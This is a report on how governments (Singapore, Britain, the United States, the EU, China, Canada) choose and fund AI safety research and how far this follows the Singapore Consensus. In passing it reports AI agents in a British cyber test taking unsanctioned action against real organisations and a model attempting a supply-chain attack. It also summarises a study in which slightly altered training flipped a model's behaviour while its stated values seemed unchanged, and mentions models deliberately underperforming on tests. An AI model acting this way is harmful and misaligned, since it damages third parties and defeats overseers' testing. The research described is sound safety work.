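Bengio and colleagues list several areas of mutual interest, where rivals lose little by sharing their work. These include risk thresholds, filters for pretraining data, protocols for agents, incident reports, the management of open-weight models, and computer chips that can prove what is running on them without revealing a company's secrets. Such chips would let countries check each other's compliance with an agreement, but engineers still have to make them efficient and fit them into existing data centres.

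The comparison with Boeing and Airbus depends on two conditions. An accident can make passengers nervous about flying in general, so each manufacturer gains when the other's aircraft are safe. Accident data are also of little help in building a cheaper aircraft. Both conditions hold for a filter that removes child abuse material from training data. No developer benefits from having that material, and a rival that receives the filter learns nothing useful about building a more capable model.

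Rival companies have already shared some testing tools and technical protocols, including between the United States and China. Anthropic built Petri, a tool that tests how models behave in long, realistic tasks, and used it in a joint exercise with OpenAI. It has also made Petri public, and the British institute has used it in its own testing. The Chinese company Alibaba and the American companies Cisco and Okta together wrote a framework for authorising agents' actions. These cases don't show that companies will share what they would rather keep to themselves.

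Some safety research helps competitors. Song and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive to share. Research on supervising very capable systems has the same problem, because it could help a rival build them sooner. The companion report adds that commercial sensitivities can hinder testing of how different companies' agents interact, although no single company can do this research alone.

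Agents present a further difficulty because, Bengio and colleagues argue, doubts about their reliability and security are a leading obstacle to selling them. If so, the first company to solve the problem will win customers, and it would lose much of that advantage by giving the solution away. The argument that firms lose nothing by sharing safety work therefore weakens as buyers value safety more. Boeing and Airbus also can't hide a crash, whereas an AI company may be able to keep an incident quiet and avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Companies may therefore need a legal duty to share incident reports, even though the reports reveal few technical secrets.

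The definition became more cautious between the two editions. In 2025 it covered research that developers "would find it in their self-interest to share widely", and in 2026 it covers research with "minimal downside risks" for those who collaborate. Neither edition measures those downsides. The claim that they are small is convincing for data filters and for protocols that identify agents, but much less so for methods that make agents reliable or draw out hidden abilities. A government that wants to fund joint work with a rival country would do best to start with the filters and identification protocols.

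### What the Consensus leaves out, and what it shares with the Report

Both editions exclude AI policy research and narrow systems. The exclusion of policy research has become harder to maintain now that resilience is a separate area. Research on how markets should work when many participants are AI agents, or on which institutions should define acceptable behaviour for them, is close to policy research. The companion report covers agents that are compromised, misused or faulty, but excludes agents that work exactly as designed while effectively pursuing the wrong goals.

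Many of the priorities also appear in the International AI Safety Report, which shares several writers with the Consensus. Each of the four main chapters of the Consensus refers readers to a matching part of the Report. Bengio and colleagues cite the 2026 edition on models that recognise when they are being tested. They also rely on the Report for the abilities that could lead to loss of control, the limits of monitoring, and the idea of resilience as the capacity to resist, absorb and recover from harm. The companion report cites the Report on errors that spread between agents.

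The Report also describes an "evidence dilemma" that affects all of this research. Governments that act early against a risk may spend money on measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, while those that wait for clear evidence may act too late. Bengio and colleagues see this as a reason to invest in early risk assessment and in more openness from developers, so that governments have better evidence before they must decide.

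## Does Singapore's research programme follow the consensus it hosted?

There is no public evidence that the Singapore Consensus changed what research Singapore funds, though Singapore is the government most likely to anchor its funding to it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) helped write both editions, and researchers from Singapore's universities contributed to them. The topics Singapore funds partly match the Consensus, but neither its main announcement of AI research money nor its most relevant recent call for proposals cites the document.

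### The national plan

On 24 January 2026 the government announced the National AI Research and Development Plan, which commits over S$1 billion to public AI research from 2025 to 2030. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's press release, *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026), lists three areas of spending: fundamental research at new research centres of excellence, applied research to help industry adopt AI, and a talent programme for people from pre-university students to professors. The centres will prioritise responsible AI, resource-efficient AI, emerging AI methodologies and general-purpose AI.

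Only one of the programme's four research areas, responsible AI, is close to AI safety, so the S$1 billion should not be called a safety budget. The Straits Times' *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* described responsible AI as designing systems that guard against malicious misuse, such as the production of harmful content. Mothership (2026) also mentioned protecting AI systems from people who try to exploit them. The other three areas would mostly make AI cheaper or more capable. Emerging methodologies, for instance, include models that act autonomously. The Straits Times' example of general-purpose AI was a system that reads research papers and analyses proteins to help develop drugs.

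The government hasn't published the share of the money that goes to responsible AI. When He Ting Ru, a member of parliament, asked how the government would divide it among the three areas, MDDI (2026) replied that "we generally do not disclose precise allocations", because it wants to respond to new opportunities. The Business Times' *Singapore doubles down on AI with S$1b R&D push amid US-China dominance* reported only that a "significant portion" would go to the research centres.

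The information the government has published is compatible with very different safety budgets. As a hypothetical example, if the centres receive 40% of S$1 billion, or S$400 million, responsible AI could get a quarter of that (S$100 million) or a twentieth (S$20 million).

The ministry refers readers to Annex A for more detail on the three areas. As of mid-October 2026, it does not appear to have announced a research centre for responsible AI, or a host, budget or list of topics for one.

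### Where ministers mention the Consensus

The ministry's press release doesn't mention the Consensus, though the annex might. Josephine Teo, the minister, mentioned it when she presented the plan at a gala dinner that evening, but not as a basis for the plan. According to the transcript, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* (Teo, 2026), she brought it up while describing her week in Davos, where she had met Yoshua Bengio. She said the government was still assessing whether a second scientists' meeting was needed. When she discussed the plan itself, she spent several minutes on resource efficiency and one sentence on responsible AI, which she gave as an example of the "other fundamental challenges".

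Teo (2026) came closest to connecting Singapore's research programme with the consensus in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, at the AI summit in India on 20 February 2026. A moderator asked how governments could turn safety science into tools for small organisations. Teo answered that the second scientists' meeting would update the research priorities, then said that Singapore also had its own programme under the national plan, with responsible AI among its interests, "so you need the two to go hand in hand".

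"The two" could mean the international priorities and the national programme. It could also mean research and practical tools, since her next sentence was about testing frameworks. Even if she meant the first, she didn't claim that the priorities had determined what the programme funds.

Teo (2026) said in another speech the same day, *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office*, that the plan would include both foundational and applied research into responsible AI, so some safety money may come from outside the research centres. She later mentioned the Consensus among Singapore's contributions to international discussions. The government also had a diplomatic use for the first edition, which TechNode Global reported in 2025 would be the foundation for a ministers' roundtable on digital trust.

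Teo linked the Consensus to money most directly in May 2026, when she opened the second scientists' meeting. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), she welcomed "offers of funding to support the global research projects prioritised through the Consensus". Funding those projects because the Consensus recommends them would be a clear case of anchoring. But Teo didn't name the funders, give a sum or mention the national plan. The offers could have come from a foundation or a company.

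### The Singapore AI Safety Institute

The institute is a partnership between IMDA and the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, IMDA develops baseline policy and deals with other countries' institutes, while the centre works with it on the technical side. The centre has a S$50 million grant, which began in October 2022, from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, the government's main research funder. The grant covers more than safety, because the centre works on trust technologies in general. For example, it gives businesses a place to try out data-sharing technologies.

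Much of the institute's testing examines how models behave in different languages. A model might refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in Malay, and an English-only benchmark would miss this. The institute has worked with its Japanese counterpart to translate local safety benchmarks. It has also examined, with Canada's institute, whether AI models that grade other models' answers are consistent across languages. It tests AI agents too, and has checked with South Korea's institute whether agents leak data during routine tasks. Outside its technical testing, it studies emotional dependency on AI and cognitive offloading, in which people leave their thinking to a machine.

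All of this fits the Consensus, but Singapore has other reasons to do it. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, Singapore officials argued that early-stage research should take regional needs into account. A government in Southeast Asia has good reason to test models in the region's languages whether or not an international group of scientists recommends it.

The institute says it continues to "align with global priorities" by contributing to events such as the scientists' meeting in Singapore. This is the closest its description of its work comes to citing the Consensus, which it doesn't name. The statement is also ambiguous, because contributing to a meeting is a way to influence priorities as well as follow them. The institute publishes the Consensus on its website beside its own test reports, but it doesn't appear to have published a work plan that explains how it chooses projects.

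Singapore chose its institute's first research areas too early for the Consensus to have influenced them. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists the institute's initial interests as testing and evaluation, safe model design and deployment, content assurance, and governance and policy. The first two closely resemble the Consensus's areas of risk assessment and development, but Singapore set up the institute in 2024, the year before the first scientists' meeting.

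### The grant calls

The most relevant recent call from AI Singapore, a national programme supported by the National Research Foundation, is the *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025). It invited technical researchers to work with social scientists and humanities scholars on four themes: discrimination, copyright, social resilience and the control of AI agents. A project could receive up to S$1.2 million over three years, including up to S$900,000 for the technical team.

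The agents theme covers alignment (making a system pursue the goals people intend), communication, and evaluation and trust. AI Singapore announced the call on 15 April 2025, 11 days before the scientists met, so it could not have cited the finished Consensus, despite the similar topics. Officials may have seen the consultation draft by then, but the call doesn't mention the scientists' work.

The Consensus could still have affected which projects won. AI Singapore scheduled its evaluation of proposals for late July to November 2025, after the first edition had come out. If two proposals on agents had similar scores, for example, reviewers could have chosen the one on monitoring because the Consensus recommends such research. The text of the call wouldn't show that influence. The list of winners would give some evidence of it, and the reviewers' comments would give more.

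Singapore was funding related work well before 2025. AI Singapore (2023) invited proposals on AI governance, with "Trustworthy AI" as the first theme. In the same year, the Digital Trust Centre's *Research Grant Call* offered up to S$2 million per project. The centre's later *Innovation Grant Call*, which appears to date from 2024, is for joint projects with companies and covers frontier AI risks, value alignment and hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up).

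### How well the topics match

The table compares Singapore's work with the four areas of the 2026 Consensus. The amount Singapore spends on each area is unknown.

| Area of the Consensus | What Singapore funds | Match | Gaps and unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests of agents and of models in several languages; studies of emotional dependency | Good | The institute's summary of its work lists no tests for biological misuse or loss of control |
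| Development | Grants for alignment and for safer model design | Partial | No theme of the 2025 joint call covers open-weight models; the plan's topics under responsible AI are unknown |
| Control | Grants for the control of agents | Partial | Unknown whether any winning project covers live monitoring or the use of AI to supervise AI |
| Societal resilience | A centre for online safety; grants for social resilience and work on disinformation | Weak | No call clearly covers incident response or faster repair of software flaws |

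The gap on open-weight models is surprising because the Consensus treats their safety as critical and Singapore's public research bodies release such models. AI Singapore and A*STAR, a state research agency, have developed the SEA-LION and MERaLiON families of open-source language models for Southeast Asia. A project on safeguards that still work after a model is modified would therefore benefit Singapore's own models. The responsible AI centre may yet start one.

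The match on resilience is weaker than the similar names make it look. The Consensus is about coping with AI failures and misuse, whereas AI Singapore's "social resilience" theme is about AI's effects on communities, including social divisions and people's reliance on AI for skills or relationships. A study of whether chatbots weaken friendships would fit that theme but wouldn't help a hospital recover from a cyberattack.

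Singapore also lacks early access to the most capable models, which research funding can't buy. On 14 October 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement with the ministry that includes technical exchanges to evaluate its models. But Koh (2026) reported in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* that the company said Singapore doesn't get priority access to models before release. She also noted that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, is a major investor in Anthropic. The state therefore has a financial interest in a company whose models it will help to evaluate, which is a reason to publish the results.

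### Did the Consensus change what Singapore pays for?

The Digital Trust Centre's grant, the institute's first interests and the grant calls above all came before the scientists met on 26 April 2025, so the published Consensus can't have prompted them. The national plan is far larger and came nine months after the meeting, but part of its S$1 billion comes from an older budget. The Straits Times reports that the money comes from two of the government's five-year research plans, for 2025 and 2030, and the earlier plan dates from 2020 (International Science Council, 2026). The Consensus could have helped to make responsible AI a priority for the new centres, but the older grants show that Singapore was already interested in the subject. A draft of the priority list from before April 2025 would largely settle whether the Consensus had that effect.

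The missing citation has several innocent explanations. The press release is short, and the only strategies it mentions are Singapore's own. Most of the plan also has little to do with safety, so a reference to the Consensus might have looked out of place beside energy-efficient chips and scholarships. The ministry may also prefer not to tie itself to a published list, so that it can reallocate funding.

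Officials may have felt no need to cite a text their colleagues had helped write. Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University sat on the committee for both editions, and Teo thanked him in her January speech for guiding students. In a research community this small, ideas from the Consensus can reach a funding plan through conversation.

A less flattering explanation is that the Consensus serves Singapore's diplomacy while economic aims determine its research budget. The press release's title, which refers to strengthening Singapore's "Position as Global AI Hub", supports this reading, as does the time Teo gave to resource efficiency. But she told the scientists in May that safety is "a vital aspect of our value proposition", meaning that companies and researchers will prefer a country where they can trust AI. If the government believes this, it has an economic reason to fund safety research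 and might have funded much the same work without the Consensus.

Better evidence may come soon, from the programme's next call. CNA's *NTU provost Christian Wolfrum appointed to lead Singapore's national AI programme* (2026) reported a change of leadership at AI Singapore on 1 July, the month the second edition of the Consensus came out. If the next call included safeguards for open-weight models, which were missing from the 2025 themes, and cited the Consensus as a reason, Singapore would have a much stronger claim to be following it.

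## How do the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and China choose what to fund?

The United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and China all fund research that the Singapore Consensus recommends. Security policy, law and domestic industry explain most of their choices, and each had chosen many of its research topics before the scientists behind the Consensus first met in April 2025.

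| Power | Main document | Who wrote it | How the money is spent | Published sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Research agenda, May 2025 | AI Security Institute | In-house teams and grants | A little under $90 million a year for the institute (estimate); £27 million from several funders for alignment grants |
| United States | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The White House | In-house testing, standards work and agency programmes | About $15 million in 2026 for the testing centre |
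| European Union | AI Act, 2024 | EU legislators | Tenders | About €9 million for one safety tender in 2025 |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024, revised 2025 | National cybersecurity standards committee | State laboratories and standards work | No public total |

### The British agenda

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK's science department and writes its own research agenda. The government renamed the institute in February 2025 to stress security and published the agenda on 6 May, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). According to *Our Research Agenda*, AISI looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially those that the most advanced AI makes worse. It also asks whether a government body is best placed to work on the solution.

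This leads to six risk areas: cyberattacks, misuse of science, crime, autonomous systems, societal resilience, and AI's influence on people. Other teams work on measurement and on solutions, which include safeguards, control and alignment.

Security agencies help to decide what the teams look for. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre identify cyberattacks that could do serious damage, and AISI then works out which skills a model would need to carry them out. By May 2025 it had built more than 80 automated tests of such skills. Human experts then look for abilities the tests missed. The Home Office and the police contribute to the work on crime in a similar way. AISI keeps part of its methods and aims secret and gives no details of its work on the misuse of science, so outsiders can't compare that part of the agenda with any consensus.

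The UK government also has an economic reason for this research, since it sees AI as central to its plans for growth and expects trust to speed up adoption. When it launched a £5 million Challenge Fund for security research in March 2025, it cited both stronger defences and fewer barriers to adoption.

In 2024 the British and American institutes did mostly empirical work, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). AISI's alignment team has since added theory. It is looking for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a system will have a property such as honesty if its training has run to completion. Other researchers would then have to show that a real model's training comes close enough to completion for the proof to apply. Few companies would expect to earn money from this work soon, which makes it a good candidate for public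 funding.

The institute does most of its work in-house, and its budget is large for the field. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and more than three times the staff. The funding ratio implies an AISI budget of a little under $90 million a year.

### How AISI awards grants

AISI's first grant scheme was for "systemic" safety, meaning the safety of the institutions and infrastructure that use AI. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* announced it at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The government argued that, with tests of models in place, the next task was to protect society as a whole. For example, a project might try to stop fake images from spreading on social media rather than change the models that make them.

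More than 300 applicants responded. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose the final 20. One project, at the University of Nottingham, studies how organisations should investigate and learn from AI incidents. Another studies AI in high-hazard industries and involves the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Twenty grants of up to £200,000 total at most £4 million, less than half of the £8.5 million announced, though the government had said the best proposals might receive more later.

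The Challenge Fund also offers up to £200,000 per project, and researchers outside Britain can apply. According to AISI's *Grants*, applicants should propose research that would not happen without the money. This rule applies the narrower public-good argument to applicants, although a funder can't easily check whether the research would have happened anyway.

The larger Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million and offers up to £1 million per project. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt (control), and how to design systems that don't attempt them (alignment). AISI divides both into questions for particular disciplines because it wants economists and mathematicians to apply as well as computer scientists.

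Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent in over 800 applications. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. In February 2026 AISI announced 60 winning projects and a total of £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

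OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also funders. These companies help pay for research into the weaknesses of their own products. That saves taxpayers money, but it gives AISI a reason to keep the companies happy. AISI's account of the selection doesn't mention any role for funders, and it would be easier to trust if AISI published its rules on conflicts of interest.

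In February, AISI promised a second round of the scheme for the summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, but promises other academic grants.

### One project from call to result

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges a grant from the Alignment Project. It came out in September 2026, about 14 months after the call opened, and bears on the second of the call's two questions.

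Developers can't show a model the right behaviour for every situation it will meet. Alignment midtraining is one proposed solution. After the first stage of training, the developer trains the model on many documents that describe certain rules or values. Developers hope the model will then follow them even in situations that later training doesn't cover.

To test this, the researchers invented a trading world in which a model chooses which crew to send on a voyage. They trained one copy on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice, so the examples didn't show which one the choice was based on.

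In tasks where the charter conflicted with profit, the copy trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit, the rate fell to 13%. In ordinary conversation, the resulting model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a tester who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

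The method also worked poorly for rules that the documents covered but the later examples didn't. The largest model followed those rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy never trained on text about the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Baines and colleagues conclude that public evidence doesn't yet show that midtraining can solve the main difficulties of aligning powerful AI. They also note that companies may use better versions of the method than the one tested, which outsiders can't check unless the companies publish more.

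A company that already relies on midtraining has less reason than a government to pay for a study like this. The project also fits the Consensus, which covers training methods and the ways a model can mislead its testers. But AISI's call is enough to explain why the project got funding.

### Does Britain follow the Consensus?

Britain does well only on the test of matching topics. AISI's agenda doesn't mention the Consensus, which is unsurprising, since AISI published the agenda ten days after the scientists' first meeting. The Alignment Project opened just over three months after that meeting and could have cited the Consensus, but AISI instead refers applicants who want more ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control.

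The topics match closely, but Britain was first on several of them. AISI announced its 20 systemic grants on 3 April 2025, before the scientists met, and resilience became a main area of the Consensus only in 2026. The May 2025 agenda includes data filtering and unlearning for open-weight models. It also includes plans to study models that recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, a problem the 2025 Consensus mentioned only briefly. In October 2026, AISI reported on its blog that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard but might not survive fine-tuning. The Consensus recommends very similar work, but AISI had planned it over a year before the 2026 edition.

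The match is probably due more to the same people being involved than to the text of the Consensus. Yoshua Bengio sits on the committee for the Consensus, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, won one of the 60 alignment grants. LawZero is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

Events also change what AISI works on. In 2026, AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI then tightened the security of its tests, and in October it published a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other organisations depend on. AISI had good reason to do that work whatever the Consensus recommended.

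### The American plan and its testing centre

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, is mostly about building AI faster but includes some safety research. Under the plan, DARPA, the defence department's research agency, is to start a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The stated reason is largely military, because commanders can't safely use a system if nobody can predict or explain what it will do. The plan also calls for better evaluation methods and for government tests of frontier models for national security risks.

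CAISI does much of the testing. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes CAISI's task under the plan as working with American developers to protect companies from security risks. CAISI cannot make developers cooperate, so it relies on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none.

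CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Dinner (2026) reported the order from NASA in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. The order did not change the legal definition, so the centre still works on AI in general, not only on systems that exceed human abilities.

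NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity risks and biological and chemical weapons, among the centre's duties. The centre also compares American systems with those of adversaries and looks for hidden weaknesses in foreign models. Abroad, it is supposed to oppose burdensome regulation of American technology and help ensure that America dominates international standards. America's world-leading industry has therefore shaped the agenda, which aims both to protect the industry's sales and to find out how far behind its rivals are.

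CAISI's initiative on standards for AI agents, started in February 2026, has a similar purpose. One of its three parts is research on agents' security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* justifies the initiative on the grounds that customers won't adopt agents they can't rely on and that competing technical standards could divide the market.

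### Money and influence in Washington

The centre has about $15 million for 2026. According to Transformer, $10 million comes from Congress and the rest is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government fund for modernising technology. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year.

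Congress is unlikely to provide that soon. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved Obernolte's bill in June 2026, but procedural rules limited the sum to $20 million. A Senate bill would give NIST, the centre's parent agency, more specific research duties, including work on standards for watermarks and on methods for attacking and defending AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. If it passes, law will shape more of the American agenda, which currently depends mostly on the president's instructions.

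That dependence has already caused problems. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. NIST's website now carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, so publication has resumed at least in part. The centre's tests also appear to have had little effect on the government's decision to restrict two Anthropic models.

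The administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites a 12 October report by The Information. The move might give the centre's findings more influence, but it could also leave a small office with fewer people to run tests and make its agenda follow political priorities more closely.

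The United States does worse than Britain at anchoring its research agenda to the Consensus. Neither the Action Plan nor the centre's list of duties cites it. The American agenda does share some topics with the Consensus, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, agents and evaluation methods. In March 2026 the centre also began work with OpenMined, a non-profit, on evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential, which is close to what the Consensus recommends on access for outside testers. But the centre's duties don't mention loss of control, and its work on agents influenced the 2026 Consensus, which cites it. If the Consensus influenced any American programme, it was most likely the Action Plan's programme on interpretability and control, which came three months after the scientists met. However, the armed forces' need for predictable systems is enough to explain that programme,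 and DARPA had already funded research on explaining AI systems for years.

### The European Union: research to enforce a law

The EU's AI Office is a regulator as well as a buyer of research. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) notes that the office has a much broader and stronger mandate than the first safety institutes. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) treats one part of the office, Unit A3, as a counterpart to the institutes.

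The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, creates a need for research. It places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These companies must test their models with up-to-date methods, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act also lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

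A law can require a test that scientists don't yet know how to do well. Suppose a developer reports that its model can't escape human control, based on a test it designed itself. The AI Office has to decide whether that test was good enough. To do so, it needs an account of how control might be lost, a list of the abilities a model would need to escape it, and its own test that the developer hasn't trained the model to pass. If the office gets this wrong, it might approve a dangerous model, or lose in court to a company with better scientists.

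In 2025 the EU's AI Office issued a tender worth about €9 million to buy knowledge about AI risks. Its six parts cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; offensive cyber abilities; loss of control; harmful manipulation; wider social risks; and software for evaluating agents. A tender suits a regulator because the buyer specifies what it needs. Grants let researchers propose their own ideas, so they are more likely to produce surprising discoveries. The EU also funds AI research through Horizon Europe, its general research programme, but those grants serve many aims besides safety.

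The tender's topics match the Consensus's chapter on risk assessment much better than its chapters on development or control, which makes sense for an office that evaluates models and doesn't build them. The topics also appeared earlier, in the Act's 2024 preamble, which mentions weapons, offensive cyber abilities and systems that escape human control, so the EU would have needed research on them even without the Consensus. An official from the AI Office contributed to the 2025 edition and may have brought ideas back to Brussels. A future tender on a subject that the Act doesn't require the office to understand, such as unlearning, would be better evidence that the Consensus influenced what the EU funds.

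### China: standards and state laboratories

China's main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework. The national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published it in September 2024 under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and revised it a year later. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the Framework covers both. It pairs risks from AI models and their use with technical and regulatory measures. It is a guide for companies, researchers and regulators and contains no budget, so it shows what the state considers important but not how much it spends on each problem.

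Law creates demand for research in China too, but it deals primarily with what chatbots say. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must follow rules on content. In 2024 TC260 set out how to check compliance using a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from challenges to state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. A company with several models and frequent updates will want automated tests, which gives universities and laboratories a reason to develop them. Some of the resulting methods could also detect dangerous advice about weapons, although enforcing political censorship is not a goal of the Consensus.

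China has no single institute that does what AISI does. Ziosi and colleagues suggested that the Chinese AI Safety Network might play a similar role. In February 2025, several leading institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in meetings with foreign institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and they do their research in their own laboratories. Researchers from all three of these institutions took part in the 2026 Consensus.

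The state-backed Shanghai laboratory also builds AI models. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. The framework sets "red lines" that developers should not cross, for cyberattacks, biological threats, manipulation and loss of control, among other dangers. The laboratory tested a range of Chinese and foreign models against these red lines. This work is much closer to the Consensus than TC260's content tests are. The framework came out less than three months after the scientists' first meeting, but a framework with tests takes time to prepare, so the laboratory had probably started before the meeting.

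The 2025 revision of the national Framework is more likely to have been influenced by the Consensus. It came out five months after the meeting and gave more attention to open-source models and to preventing loss of control, both of which the Consensus covers. But the 2024 edition had already warned that AI might one day escape human control, and the success of DeepSeek's open-weight models in early 2025 gave Chinese regulators a domestic reason to think about open-source risks. The Framework doesn't appear to cite the Consensus, and without budgets or drafts outsiders can't tell whether the Consensus changed any Chinese spending.

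### Where the topics coincide

Cybersecurity is the clearest example of a priority that all four share for different reasons. Britain studies AI-assisted attacks because its security agencies expect to face them. The United States studies them to protect its companies and assess its rivals. The EU's AI Office needs tests to enforce the AI Act, and in China a cybersecurity committee writes the main AI safety document. Each would probably fund such research even if the Consensus didn't exist.

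Governments also have different reasons to study open-weight models. Many of the best ones are Chinese, so China's regulators have a domestic industry to consider. Britain and the United States want to know how soon those models will match the abilities of the best closed ones. AISI found in 2026 that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI and CAISI also jointly tested a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models. These studies help governments estimate how long they have to prepare, but they don't make open-weight models safer. That is the harder problem, and the one on which the Consensus calls for more research.

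The agendas differ most over loss of control. Britain has teams working on it, the AI Office included it in a tender, and China's Framework warns of it. The American centre concentrates on risks it can demonstrate now, which makes its findings easier to defend but leaves it with less to say about dangers that haven't yet appeared. If American officials used the Consensus to look for gaps in their programme, loss of control would be the first to examine.

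## How do Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia choose what to fund?

Of these five countries, Canada has the clearest link between its research grants and an international expert text, which is the International AI Safety Report rather than the Singapore Consensus. Japan and South Korea concentrate on testing and guidance, India wants tools that suit its own languages and society, and Australia's institute is too new to have much of a record.

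### Canada

The Canadian government founded its AI safety institute within the federal innovation ministry in November 2024. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) put the initial budget at C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's estimated budget.

Canada funds AI safety research in two streams. The government pays CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, $27 million to fund projects that scientists propose, and the National Research Council runs projects that the government chooses. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, reports 13 government-directed projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of autonomous agents.

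CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) connected the spending to the Bletchley Declaration. The Declaration is a reason to fund safety research in general, but it isn't a research agenda. According to Lowey's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (2025), the CIFAR programme used the International AI Safety Report as a guide for choosing its first topics. The programme's co-directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, planned to start with current and emerging risks such as deepfakes and breaches of privacy. They left aside the possibility that far more intelligent AI might threaten human survival and excluded AI's energy use. The Report doesn't rank research topics, so the Canadians had to decide which of its risks to put first.

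By March 2026 CIFAR had announced four rounds of grants.

| Announced | Round | Awards | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Catalyst grants | 10 projects at $100,000 each | Misinformation, trustworthy language models, safety in real-world uses |
| November 2025 | Solution Networks | 2 networks at $700,000 each | Dialect bias; AI-made content in courts |
| February 2026 | Canadian share of the British-led Alignment Project | 4 projects at $165,000 each for a year | Alignment, using game theory, statistics and physics |
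| March 2026 | Catalyst grants, second round | 8 projects, over $1 million in total | Social science and humanities |

*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) puts the 2025 awards at $2.4 million, so the two networks received more than half the year's money. *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* (Academica) lists their subjects as dialect bias and protecting courts from AI-made content. The Report covers both bias and fake content, but a reader could not have predicted from it that these two subjects would get the largest grants. Canada's courts and linguistic minorities probably explain the choice better.

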